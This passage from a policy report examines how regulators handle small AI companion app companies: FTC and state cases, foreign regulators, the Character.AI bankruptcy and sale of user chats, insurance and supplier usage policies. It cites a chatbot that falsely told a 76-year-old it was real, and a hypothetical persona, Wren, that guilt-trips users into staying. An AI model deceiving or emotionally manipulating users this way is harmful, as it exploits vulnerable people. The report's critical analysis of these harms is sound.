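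The State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021. Two months later, DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop calling the service a robot lawyer, but the advertisements continued. The FTC's earliest screenshots of them date from March 2023, and it announced its case in September 2024. The FTC approved the final order by five votes to none in January 2025. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 (equal to about 5,400 two-month subscriptions), notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence (FTC, 2025). The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations (ABA Journal, *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*).

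The FTC compared what DoNotPay had promised with what the company had checked, so it did not need to decide how good a legal chatbot has to be. This approach makes cases easier to win, but it also lets a company avoid liability by promising less. If DoNotPay had sold the same letters as unchecked templates, the FTC would have had no basis for most of its case. Dovecote promises users only a friend who paints, so its advertising contains little that a regulator could disprove.

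### Workado's borrowed model

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that it claimed could detect with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, undergraduates in Norway had trained the model behind the tool for a thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. Workado had not fine-tuned or tested it.

The students had trained the model only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, including text from models the students had never used. In the students' published tests on a mixture of human and AI-written text from outside academia, the model was right at best 74.5% of the time, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the overall accuracy,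 which makes the tool look somewhat worse than the complaint does.

The students who supplied the model had documented it honestly, but the company that sold it ignored their documentation. The FTC held the company responsible for its own claim and took no action against the students. The case is a clear example of dividing duties along a supply chain, and it required no AI-specific law.

The remedy was mild, however. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about its detectors, keep that evidence, email eligible customers and file four yearly compliance reports. It does not require the company to pay anything. Workado had charged $49 a month for unlimited use from September 2023 to August 2024, so someone who subscribed throughout would have spent about $540.

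### Rytr and the limits of liability for misuse

Rytr sold a writing tool that could, among other things, generate customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and of unfairly offering a service that could generate endless reviews without regard for the truth. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to an order banning it from selling any service for writing reviews, and the FTC approved the order that December, with Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

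A year later the FTC, with Ferguson now its chairman, set the order aside by two votes to none. Its reasoning affects anyone who supplies an AI tool to others. The FTC accepted that a company can be liable for equipping others to deceive people, and named three situations in which this has happened:

- The company supplies deceptive marketing material that sellers then use.
- The product is deceptive in itself.
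- The company knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners thought none of these fitted Rytr. The tool could write an honest first draft of a review, and the original complaint neither alleged that any false review had been published nor offered evidence of injury to consumers. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, said the agency would focus on "fraud and tangible consumer harm".

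Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, interprets the decision as ruling out cases that rest mainly on speculation about how customers might misuse a product. That would protect Dovecote's supplier more than Dovecote. A supplier that knows nothing of Wren has done little more than make a general-purpose tool, but if it had reason to know that a customer was breaking the law, it could still fall under the third situation. Dovecote's company can't use this defense for what Wren says to a lonely user, because nobody is misusing the app. The FTC would still need evidence that Wren had injured people or was likely to.

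The FTC's objection to the original complaint seems sound, since investigators had apparently not traced any fake review to someone who read it. Its second reason for setting the order aside is less reassuring. The agency was reviewing past cases, as President Trump's AI Action Plan required, to find orders that burdened innovation. Small AI companies under older orders now have a reason to ask for the same treatment.

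### BetterHelp, Cerebral and NGL

The FTC has won more money in cases about intimate data. It accused BetterHelp, an online counseling service, of promising to keep information about users' mental health private and then sharing it with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds, and the FTC finalized the order in July 2023. The refunds went to people who had paid for the service between August 2017 and December 2020.

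Cerebral, an online mental health clinic, had passed on data about nearly 3.2 million people through tracking tools on its website and apps. It had also mailed postcards that revealed patients' treatment to anyone who saw them. In April 2024 it agreed to refund $5.1 million and accept a near-total ban on using health information for advertising. More specific laws on addiction treatment and online subscriptions also applied, so the FTC could seek a civil penalty. The order set the penalty at $10 million, but Cerebral had to pay only $2 million because it couldn't afford the rest. The FTC had also named Cerebral's former chief executive, who did not join the settlement.

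Neither company was small by Dovecote's standards. BetterHelp belongs to Teladoc, a listed company. NGL, an anonymous-messaging app popular with teenagers, is closer to being small. Its users posted a link inviting friends to message them anonymously. According to the FTC, NGL itself sent some of these messages, such as "are you straight?", and made them look as if they came from friends. It then charged up to $9.99 a week to reveal the senders, but gave paying users only useless hints. It also claimed that AI filtered out bullying.

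In July 2024, NGL and its two founders settled with the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney for $5 million, about two and a half years after the app launched. The settlement bars them from offering anonymous messaging to anyone under 18, the first time the FTC had banned a service from serving minors. In September 2025, the FTC sued the maker of Sendit, a similar app, and its chief executive on much the same grounds.

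| Company | Main allegation | Payment | Other main terms | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Untested claims about a legal chatbot | $193,000 | Evidence for claims | 22 months from the FTC's first screenshots |
| Workado | False accuracy claim | None | Evidence for claims | 22 months from the FTC's first screenshots |
| Rytr | Tool could write fake reviews | None | Ban on review tools, later set aside | Under 3 months from announcement to order |
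| BetterHelp | Shared mental health data | $7.8 million | Limits on data sharing | 31 months after the refund period ended |
| Cerebral | Shared mental health data, hard to cancel | $7.1 million | Ban on most advertising uses of health data | 13 months after it notified patients |
| NGL | Fake messages, false claims, children's data | $5 million | No users under 18 | About 30 months after launch |

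The times in the last column are measured from different starting points, so they are only a rough guide. Still, an app could launch, attract a million users and shut down in the time most of these cases took.

None of the six cases depended on how a chatbot treated a distressed person. Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, likewise describes the FTC's recent AI complaints as about deceptive claims. Of the six, the NGL case comes closest, because the company's own software sent upsetting messages to teenagers, but the FTC could still point to a lie about who had written them. The FTC could make a similar argument if Wren tells a 15-year-old that it is human. If Wren instead admits to being software and then pleads with the teenager to stay, the agency would have to prove unfairness.

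### A study of seven companies

On September 11, 2025, the FTC announced a study of chatbots that act as companions. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to answer detailed questions even when it isn't investigating a particular violation. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Meta owns Instagram, so the seven recipients belong to six corporate groups. Only Character Technologies specialized in companions.

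None of the companies in the FTC's study was a small deployer. Snap built its chatbot on other companies' models, so the study may show how such a company tests its product, but Snap has thousands of employees. The FTC may have kept the list short partly because a federal paperwork law requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more companies. Studying large companies also makes sense if the aim is to cover most users, but it will leave legislators with little evidence about the hundreds of companion apps that are each run by a handful of people.

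The FTC's questions would suit Dovecote well. The agency asked how the companies make money from users' attention, how they design and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with the contents of conversations. It focused on children and teenagers. In February 2026 the chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) asked the FTC to look at older and disabled people too. They cited the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had suffered a stroke and was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot he thought was a woman. The chatbot had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him an address.

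In June 2026 Ferguson told Miller and Swift (2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*) that the forthcoming report could give lawmakers evidence in place of anecdotes. It would also guide the agency's own enforcement, though he signaled a cautious start. By early December, 15 months after the study began, the FTC did not appear to have published the report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had warned at the study's start that such reports often take years, and one on social media and video companies took almost four. Meanwhile, Connecticut has enacted SB 5, California has enacted Adam's Law, and New York has enacted its second companion law, without the study's findings.

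A complaint about a smaller company has produced even less. In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They accused its maker, Luka, of misrepresenting research on the app's benefits, using invented testimonials, and designing the chatbot to make people emotionally dependent. The complaint is 67 pages long, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

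The first two accusations resemble those against DoNotPay and should be fairly easy to check. The FTC has announced no action on any of them, and it left Luka out of the study eight months later. It may be investigating in private, as it usually does, and it has no duty to answer outside groups. Its known inquiries involve much larger companies. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* (2026).

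### Steering and health data

On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) also proposed a new theory of deception, asking for comments on a policy statement about AI companies that adjust their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. President Trump had ordered such a statement the previous December. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the commissioners argue that companies market chatbots as accurate and objective, so customers reasonably expect chatbots to aim for accuracy and objectivity. A company that secretly steers its chatbot toward some other goal may therefore be deceiving its customers. Honest mistakes caused by the technology's limits generally wouldn't count as deception, and a company could protect itself with a prominent disclosure.

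The proposal appears to be aimed mainly at state law. The FTC argues that Colorado's AI statute pushes companies to alter answers to avoid liability for discrimination, and that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

Keith Fentonmiller objects to the FTC's proposal in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). He argues that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects, and that it hasn't identified a single deceived customer. He also doubts that disclosure would work. A Catholic chatbot called Truthly, for example, discloses its religious outlook but also advertises that it tells the truth, so it might face a deception case for doing what its users want. Noble and Tsukayama say in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth".

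Civil rights groups have a different complaint. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy, even though biased systems are often inaccurate. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups asked the agency to withdraw the proposed policy. The FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

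The free-speech objections seem strong where the FTC would have to judge whether an answer is politically neutral, but they have less force against a commercial goal that a company hides from its users. Inside Privacy describes the proposal as covering "ideological or other objectives". If Dovecote instructed Wren to keep users talking, and told them only that Wren wanted to be their friend, the FTC could call keeping them talking an undisclosed objective. The commissioners have given no sign of planning to use the theory this way, and Dovecote could probably defeat it by adding a clear notice.

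State laws on companion chatbots should mostly survive even if the FTC adopts the statement. Giving a suicidal user a crisis line number doesn't make a chatbot less accurate, and forbidding it to claim to be human makes it more accurate.

In September 2026 the FTC withdrew a 2021 policy statement that said health apps must tell users about data breaches. CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers* reports that the agency did so because the statement had brought little benefit, a formal rule had since replaced it, and the White House wanted less informal guidance. Health apps must still notify users, though the first headlines suggested otherwise. The FTC had written the policy into a binding rule in 2024, as Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps* explains.

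The rule's future is less certain. When the FTC adopted it, Holyoak objected that its definitions would "sweep a large swath of apps" under the law, in a dissent posted on the FTC's website that Ferguson joined. An agency led by an opponent of the rule may not enforce it vigorously. CyberScoop also reports that experts are concerned about gaps in the rules for AI products that give medical advice. A therapy-style app that imports records from a phone's health software might have to report a breach, while Wren, which has only what its users type, might not.

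When the FTC withdrew the 2021 statement, it noted that guidance generally creates no binding obligations. Two months earlier, it had suggested that another policy statement could help show that federal law overrides Colorado's, and the two positions are hard to reconcile.

### What the states have won

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and many allow civil penalties for a first violation. The maximum per violation is $2,500 under California's general unfair-competition law and $10,000 in Texas. State attorneys general could therefore penalize a small company more heavily than the FTC usually can. Their largest result so far, however, was against a very large company, Meta. In the summer of 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and change its social media platforms, according to *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay,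 2026).

The attorneys general have followed the same pattern in their chatbot cases, filing most of the suits against OpenAI. Kentucky sued Character.AI, which is smaller than OpenAI but not a small company, and its bankruptcy now makes any payment doubtful. The attorneys general do know about smaller companies. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to 13 AI companies, including the makers of Replika, Nomi and Chai, about harmful and overly flattering answers, but the letter carried no penalty.

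Texas acted against a small deployer in September 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarize patients' records. It had advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, a figure the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied breaking the law but agreed to explain how it measured errors and to warn customers of its products' risks. It paid nothing, and Workado, in a nearly identical case, was not fined either.

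San Francisco brought the most successful American action against small sellers of sexual imagery. In August 2024 its city attorney, who can enforce California's unfair-competition law, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites. People had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. This outcome helps the people in the photographs more than most fines would, provided that the operators don't return under new names.

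The city didn't need an AI-specific law. California already banned distributing sexual images without consent, and its unfair-competition law lets prosecutors act against a business that breaks almost any other law. But a company whose companion chatbot manipulates a lonely adult may not be breaking any other law unless a legislature has passed one that covers it. A use rule like SB 243 could help fill that gap.

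### Australia and Britain

Regulators with specific online-safety powers have pursued smaller companies more directly. In September 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner formally warned a British company behind several nudification services, which students had used to make sexual images of classmates. The services were receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company faced a possible fine of A$49.5 million, and by late November it had blocked Australians from three of the services. Those three remained available in other countries, and teenagers in Australia could get around the block by disguising their phone's location.

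In October 2025 the Commissioner also ordered four AI companion companies, Character Technologies and the makers of Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, to explain how they protected children from sexual content and self-harm. The last three are far smaller than any company in the FTC's study, which began a month earlier. A company that refuses to answer can be fined up to A$825,000 a day. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services that can produce sexual material to check users' ages.

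Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has fined a small nudification company under the Online Safety Act. It began investigating Itai Tech, which ran Undress.cc, in May 2025, and that November fined it £50,000 for having no proper age checks and £5,000 for ignoring a request for information. By then, Itai Tech had blocked visitors from Britain. The case took about six months, partly because the allegation was simple. An investigator can see in minutes whether a pornographic site checks ages, but proving that an AI persona caused someone's death could take years.

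Ofcom fined Itai Tech for letting children use its site, not for harm to the women in the pictures. A site that made the same images behind a good age check would have avoided this fine. In January 2026 Ofcom opened a similar investigation into Novi, which runs a companion service that offers sexual content. Around the same time, Ofcom explained that the Act did not cover every chatbot. A chatbot that talks only with its user, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography could fall outside the law altogether. Wren might have been such a chatbot. The British government promised the following month to close this gap.

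## When the responsible company cannot pay

Cerebral, the online clinic that shared its patients' data, paid only $2 million of a $10 million penalty because it couldn't afford the rest. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. People who win a case against such a company may collect very little. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company also has less reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it owns.

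### What a company has to lose

Suppose a companion app has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a precaution costing $200,000 a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is

1% × $100 million = $1 million a year,

so the precaution is worth five times what it costs. But if the company has only $5 million in assets, the most it can lose is $5 million. Its own expected loss is

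1% × $5 million = $50,000 a year.

The company saves $150,000 a year by doing without the precaution, and its users bear nearly all the risk.

More generally, suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of a harm of size *h* by *r*. The precaution is worth taking when *c* is less than *r* × *h*, but a company with assets *a* gains from it only when *c* is less than *r* times the smaller of *h* and *a*. In the example, the company would need more than $20 million in assets to gain from the $200,000 precaution.

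| Company's assets | Its expected loss per year | Pays $200,000 to remove the risk? | Pays $20,000 to remove the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | No | No |
| $5 million | $50,000 | No | Yes |
| $50 million | $500,000 | Yes | Yes |

Raising the damages gives a company no more reason to be careful once they exceed what it owns. If Dovecote's company has $100,000, it couldn't pay the $1 million that 1,000 injured users could claim under SB 243, and it would still lose at most $100,000 if a legislature raised that sum to $10 million.

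Holding the company liable only when it was careless helps somewhat. Suppose the $200,000 precaution halves the risk instead of removing it. A company that is liable for all harm, careless or not, would need $40 million in assets before the precaution was worthwhile. If taking the precaution frees the company from liability, it needs only $20 million, but the company with $5 million still won't take the precaution.

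Shavell's model leaves out conscience, reputation and hopes of future profit, which may make Dovecote's founders more careful than the company's assets alone would. But owners can take money out of a company before anyone sues, so the company may have even less to lose than its accounts suggest.

### Why Character.AI ran out of money

Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, is the most complete example so far of what happens when an AI companion company fails. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets. In one court filing, the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

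Most of those costs were for computing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. Pay and benefits added about $2.5 million a month. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

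Even in its best month for revenue, the company would therefore have fallen more than $4 million short of its 2026 computing and staff costs, before legal fees. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company admits its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Lawsuits and regulators, then, did not destroy Character.AI. Italy's €158,000 fine equaled about half a day of the company's computing costs in 2025.

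The legal trouble did make Character.ai hard to rescue. From August 2025 an investment bank approached about 28 possible buyers and partners and received one proposal, which did not lead to a deal. Those approached liked the product but thought "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great", according to a banker's later declaration quoted by Rijo (2026), *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*.

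The company had started by training its own models. In August 2024 it announced that it would make more use of other companies' models alongside its own, in a statement that the programmer Willison quoted on a blog. Adams says it later cut costs by further training open-weight models instead of developing models from scratch. By the end, it was building its product much as a small deployer that fine-tunes an open-weight model would, but it still couldn't cover its costs.

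### Selling the conversations

A bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and Character.AI's assets for sale included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Giella's Newsweek article, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In the chats, users had talked about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The records also included internet addresses and the risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged.

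Many of those users had reason to think nobody else would read their chats. When a user asked whether conversations were private, the chatbot promised not to share them without permission, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). But the company's privacy policy was "ambiguous", in the department's view, and suggested that the company could sell at least some chats.

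On November 14 the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app, brand, models and user data, with an offer of $10 million in cash. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that the bidder had existed for one day. Its backer was Octave, a New York investment firm.

Character.AI's signed sale contract depended on a court order that would let the chats move without further consent from users and clear the buyer of liability for anything the chatbots had said before the sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that Character.AI's promises in the contract about consent, age checks and minors lapsed when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period afterward.

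The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected on November 20. They argued that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data and would face no limits on how it used the chats. They also asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. At the states' urging, the court had already ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect users.

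At the auction on December 1, Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate license to some of the company's technology for $20 million. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to complete them around December 31.

The company announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) and denied that it was selling user data to "a data buyer". It says the chats are moving so that people can keep using their accounts. It also says the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them.

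That is a real improvement for minors if the judge approves it and the company can identify them. The transferred database may still include data from a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. The company has not explained whether it will delete the minors' data it withholds, or what will happen to chats that users wrote at 16 if they have since turned 18.

The models are also part of the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them, and wants the court to pause the sale until someone has traced the training data. The FTC has required companies to delete models before. In 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from young children. But the company being sold is losing millions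 of dollars a month, so a pause would leave less money for the people waiting for compensation.

### Where injured users stand in line

American bankruptcy law sets the order in which creditors are paid. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, from the proceeds of those assets. The costs of the bankruptcy itself, including lawyers' and bankers' fees, come next, followed by certain wages, customer refunds and taxes. Injured users then share what is left with the landlord, software vendors and other ordinary creditors, in proportion to their claims. If Character.AI went bankrupt, a subscriber who had prepaid for a year could be refunded, up to a limit, before a parent with a claim over a child's death was paid.

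The two winning bids total $44.7 million in cash, but Disney had paid $7.5 million of its share before the bankruptcy, leaving about $37 million in new money. At its August rate of losses, the company would use up more than half of that by the end of December. Its losses may have shrunk since, because Disney took on most of the staff.

Suppose $15 million remains for ordinary creditors, who have $50 million in business claims, and injured users prove another $100 million. Each creditor would receive

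$15 million ÷ $150 million = 10 cents on the dollar.

A family with a $5 million award would get $500,000, perhaps years after the death and before paying its own lawyer.

The family couldn't make up the difference by suing the new owner, because the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The characters, brand and app would continue under Smirks and Pangs, but responsibility for past harm would stay with the seller, which would no longer have a product.

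Selling this way gets more money for past victims. If a buyer had to take on every old claim, it would offer less or walk away, as most of the 28 parties approached earlier did, and creditors, including the injured users, might receive almost nothing. But the arrangement also lets future owners and investors acquire a dangerous product without paying for the damage it has already done.

Some families had sued Google as well as Character Technologies, so they had a defendant that could pay. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide, brought the best-known of these cases. The court dismissed it in October 2026 after a settlement, so no judge or jury decided who was responsible.

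### Smaller companies and anonymous operators

Character.AI is an imperfect example of a small company that can't pay. The states put its audience at more than 20 million monthly users, although the Justice Department put it at 12 million in its filing. Investors led by Andreessen Horowitz invested $150 million in 2023, at a valuation of $1 billion. The company also owned models, patents and a well-known brand, so it had assets to auction and enough money to pay for lawyers and a court process.

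A company the size of Dovecote's might have a few laptops, a system prompt and $100,000 in the bank. Administering a bankruptcy could cost more than that, so the founders might just close the company. They would probably not have to notify 42 attorneys general. Without a bankruptcy case, there would be no auction and no judge to appoint an ombudsman. One founder could keep a copy of the database or quietly sell it.

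Such a sale might well break privacy or consumer-protection law, but someone would have to find out about it first. Even if a family won a $5 million judgment and collected everything the company had, it would recover only 2 percent of the award.

An anonymous operator abroad has even less to fear. The earlier calculation assumed that a company which caused harm would certainly have to answer for it. If the chance of anyone identifying it, suing it and collecting is only one in ten, the expected loss of the $5 million company falls from $50,000 to

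1% × 10% × $5 million = $5,000 a year.

For a nudification service like Clothoff, the chance may be lower still. Even with $50 million, its operator would be judgment-proof in practice if the money were in an account that no American court could reach.

### Duties before launch

One remedy is to require precautions before anyone is hurt. In separate work in the 1980s, Shavell argued that safety regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when the company responsible can't pay for the harm. California's Adam's Law partly follows this approach by requiring operators that admit children to assess the risks before they release a new chatbot. A rule that makes Dovecote check ages applies whether the company has $100,000 or $100 million.

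However, a fine is no more effective than a damages award against a company that cannot pay, so the authority also needs the power to take the product off the market. That power worked against Replika, but a founder who has already decided to close the company has no reason to cooperate.

Prior approval would be stricter but harder to run. A regulator would have to examine hundreds of apps, many of which earn too little to pay for the examination. Dovecote could also rewrite Wren's persona within hours of passing. Cheap precautions that an inspector can check at any time, such as a crisis referral, suit small companies better.

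### Compulsory insurance

A company with few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In the original example, full cover would cost the company at least $1 million a year, though it expects to lose only $50,000. A legislature could make insurance a condition of selling a companion app, as states already do for driving a car.

If the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the $200,000 precaution, it can charge $1 million for coverage if the company hasn't and almost nothing if it has. Taking the precaution then saves the company money. Injured users could also collect from the insurer, and payouts under a liability policy generally don't go to the company's landlord and other creditors.

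Shavell found that the result reverses if the insurer can't observe how careful its customer is. The premium is then the same however careful the company is, and the company no longer has even its own $5 million at risk. It would take less care than it would without insurance, although its victims would be more likely to receive money.

An insurer could assess some of Wren's risk by testing the age check and sending the app a few hundred veiled suicidal remarks each month. Pricing that risk would be harder without figures on how often bad responses lead to injuries. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

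The other objection is cost. If Wren had a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm, a fair premium would be at least $100,000 a year. Companion apps outside the top tenth earn about $60,000 a year on average, so most of them would close if they had to pay that much. That would be the right outcome for an app that does more harm than good, but useful apps could close too. Revenue is a poor measure of the good an app does, since nearly all its users may be on the free tier, and a nervous insurer might charge a careful company as much as a reckless one.

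Compulsory insurance seems most promising for companies with enough revenue to pay a premium but too few assets to pay damages for a death. A legislature could start by requiring modest cover, perhaps $1 million, and raise the minimum as insurers gather claims data. The requirement would not affect Clothoff, which would ignore it.

### Making founders and investors pay

Limited liability normally protects a company's owners from its debts, but they are still liable for their own wrongdoing. The FTC's settlement with the anonymous-messaging app NGL covered its two founders as well as the company. If Dovecote's founders wrote the persona and ignored reports that users were in danger, a court might hold them personally responsible.

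This increases the amount at stake. If two founders each have $500,000 and the company has $100,000, the most they can jointly lose rises from $100,000 to $1.1 million. At a 1% annual risk, their expected loss rises from $1,000 to $11,000 a year. They would now buy some cheap precautions that weren't worth buying when only the company's money was at risk, but still not the $200,000 one.

Personal liability is more useful against founders who close one company and open another, because an order against a founder can still apply after the first company closes. It is harder to justify against a director who had no part in designing the product. A broad rule could also discourage cautious people from joining these companies, leaving the companies to founders who own nothing or don't expect to be caught.

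In 1991, the legal scholars Hansmann and Kraakman proposed going further by making shareholders pay for injuries that the company can't cover, in proportion to the shares they own. Under this rule, Character.AI's investors would have had a strong reason, before putting in $150 million, to ask how its chatbots treated suicidal teenagers. But they might have held their shares through shell companies, or not invested at all. The rule would also add little in Dovecote's case if its founders own all the shares.

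### Limits on selling intimate data

American bankruptcy law already restricts some sales of personal data. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing data to outsiders, the company can sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy or if, after an ombudsman has been involved, the judge approves it. But the company writes the policy, so Dovecote could include a sentence allowing it to transfer users' data in a bankruptcy. Few lonely people would read it before confiding in Wren.

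A stronger law could bind every buyer to the promises the original company made, including any promise to delete data on request. The states want roughly this for Character.AI. In October, 40 attorneys general set nine conditions for anyone who acquired its platform and data. The template contract filed three weeks later contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

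Another option is to move only the accounts of users who agree and delete the rest after a fixed period. People who wanted to keep their characters could do so. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America fears advertising-technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. This rule would prevent them from getting most of those chats.

Creditors, including some injured users, would object that such limits reduce the price. Judging by the auction, the loss would be at most about $1.30 for each adult US account, which is what Smirks and Pangs offered in cash if the app, brand, models and foreign accounts are assumed to be worth nothing. An investor who intends to run the platform should also be willing to honor its privacy promises. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the nonprofit that bought it for $305 million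 agreed to keep its privacy policy.

None of these rules would help if Dovecote's founders shut down without going to court. Users of a company that may close suddenly need protection while it is still operating, such as a legal limit on how long it can keep conversations. That would leave less for anyone to sell, though Wren would forget some of what users had said.

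## Can model suppliers and app stores police the companies that depend on them?

While Dovecote's company is still in business, its supplier can disconnect Wren within minutes and an app store can stop new downloads. Neither needs a court order or has to collect a fine. The Garante, by contrast, took 26 months to go from blocking Replika to fining its maker. A few suppliers and two app stores deal with thousands of small deployers every day. Their speed and reach make them attractive enforcers, provided they look for the right things and have a reason to act on what they find.

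### What the suppliers' rules cover

Suppliers set conditions in usage policies, which customers accept as part of their contracts. The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the Claude models and the products that other companies build on them. Google's rules for developers who rent its Gemini models are mainly in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Meta attached a license and a use policy to Llama 3.3, an open-weight model it released in December 2024.

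| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | Meta (Llama 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companions | No specific rule; no manipulating or deceiving people | No specific rule; no manipulative techniques; must disclose AI | No specific rule; no passing off AI content as human to deceive | No specific rule; no passing off output as human |
| Minors | Allowed, without sexual or violent role-play | Allowed, with extra safeguards | No apps aimed at or likely to attract under-18s | No exploitation of children; age gates where the law requires them |
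| Therapy | Licensed professional must be involved in advice that requires a license | Qualified person must review any diagnosis or treatment | No medical advice or clinical use | No unlicensed practice |
| Sexual content for adults | No sexual violence or non-consensual content | None, including erotic chats | None made for sexual gratification | No sexual solicitation |

None of the four has a rule written for companion chatbots, so Dovecote's staff would have to decide whether a character who hates goodbyes breaks a more general rule. Anthropic forbids products that use "manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". A chatbot that acts hurt when its user logs off might break that rule, but Dovecote could reply that a sad goodbye doesn't impair anyone's judgment. Connecticut's SB 5 is clearer, at least for minors, because it specifically mentions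 simulated loneliness and guilt.

The suppliers' rules differ most on sexual content and on use by children. A company that wants Wren to act as an adult's lover can't use Claude, but it may be able to use an OpenAI model, since OpenAI's policy has no general ban on sexual content for consenting adults. Google has the strictest rule on minors, which, read literally, keeps the Gemini API out of every talking toy and most homework helpers.

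Anthropic's rule on therapy is also strict. A qualified person must review any recommendation that diagnoses or treats a mental health condition before it reaches the patient, and a chatbot that replies immediately at any hour can't meet that requirement. But Anthropic exempts "wellness content", such as education about sleep and stress, which gives therapy-style apps a reason to call themselves wellness apps.

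OpenAI used to review its customers' products before launch. The changelog for its policy shows that it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their applications two weeks later. Companies that resell direct access to its models still need OpenAI's prior approval, but it expressly exempts those that only build a model into an app. Dovecote can therefore go on sale without anyone at OpenAI knowing about Wren.

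### How a supplier finds a breach

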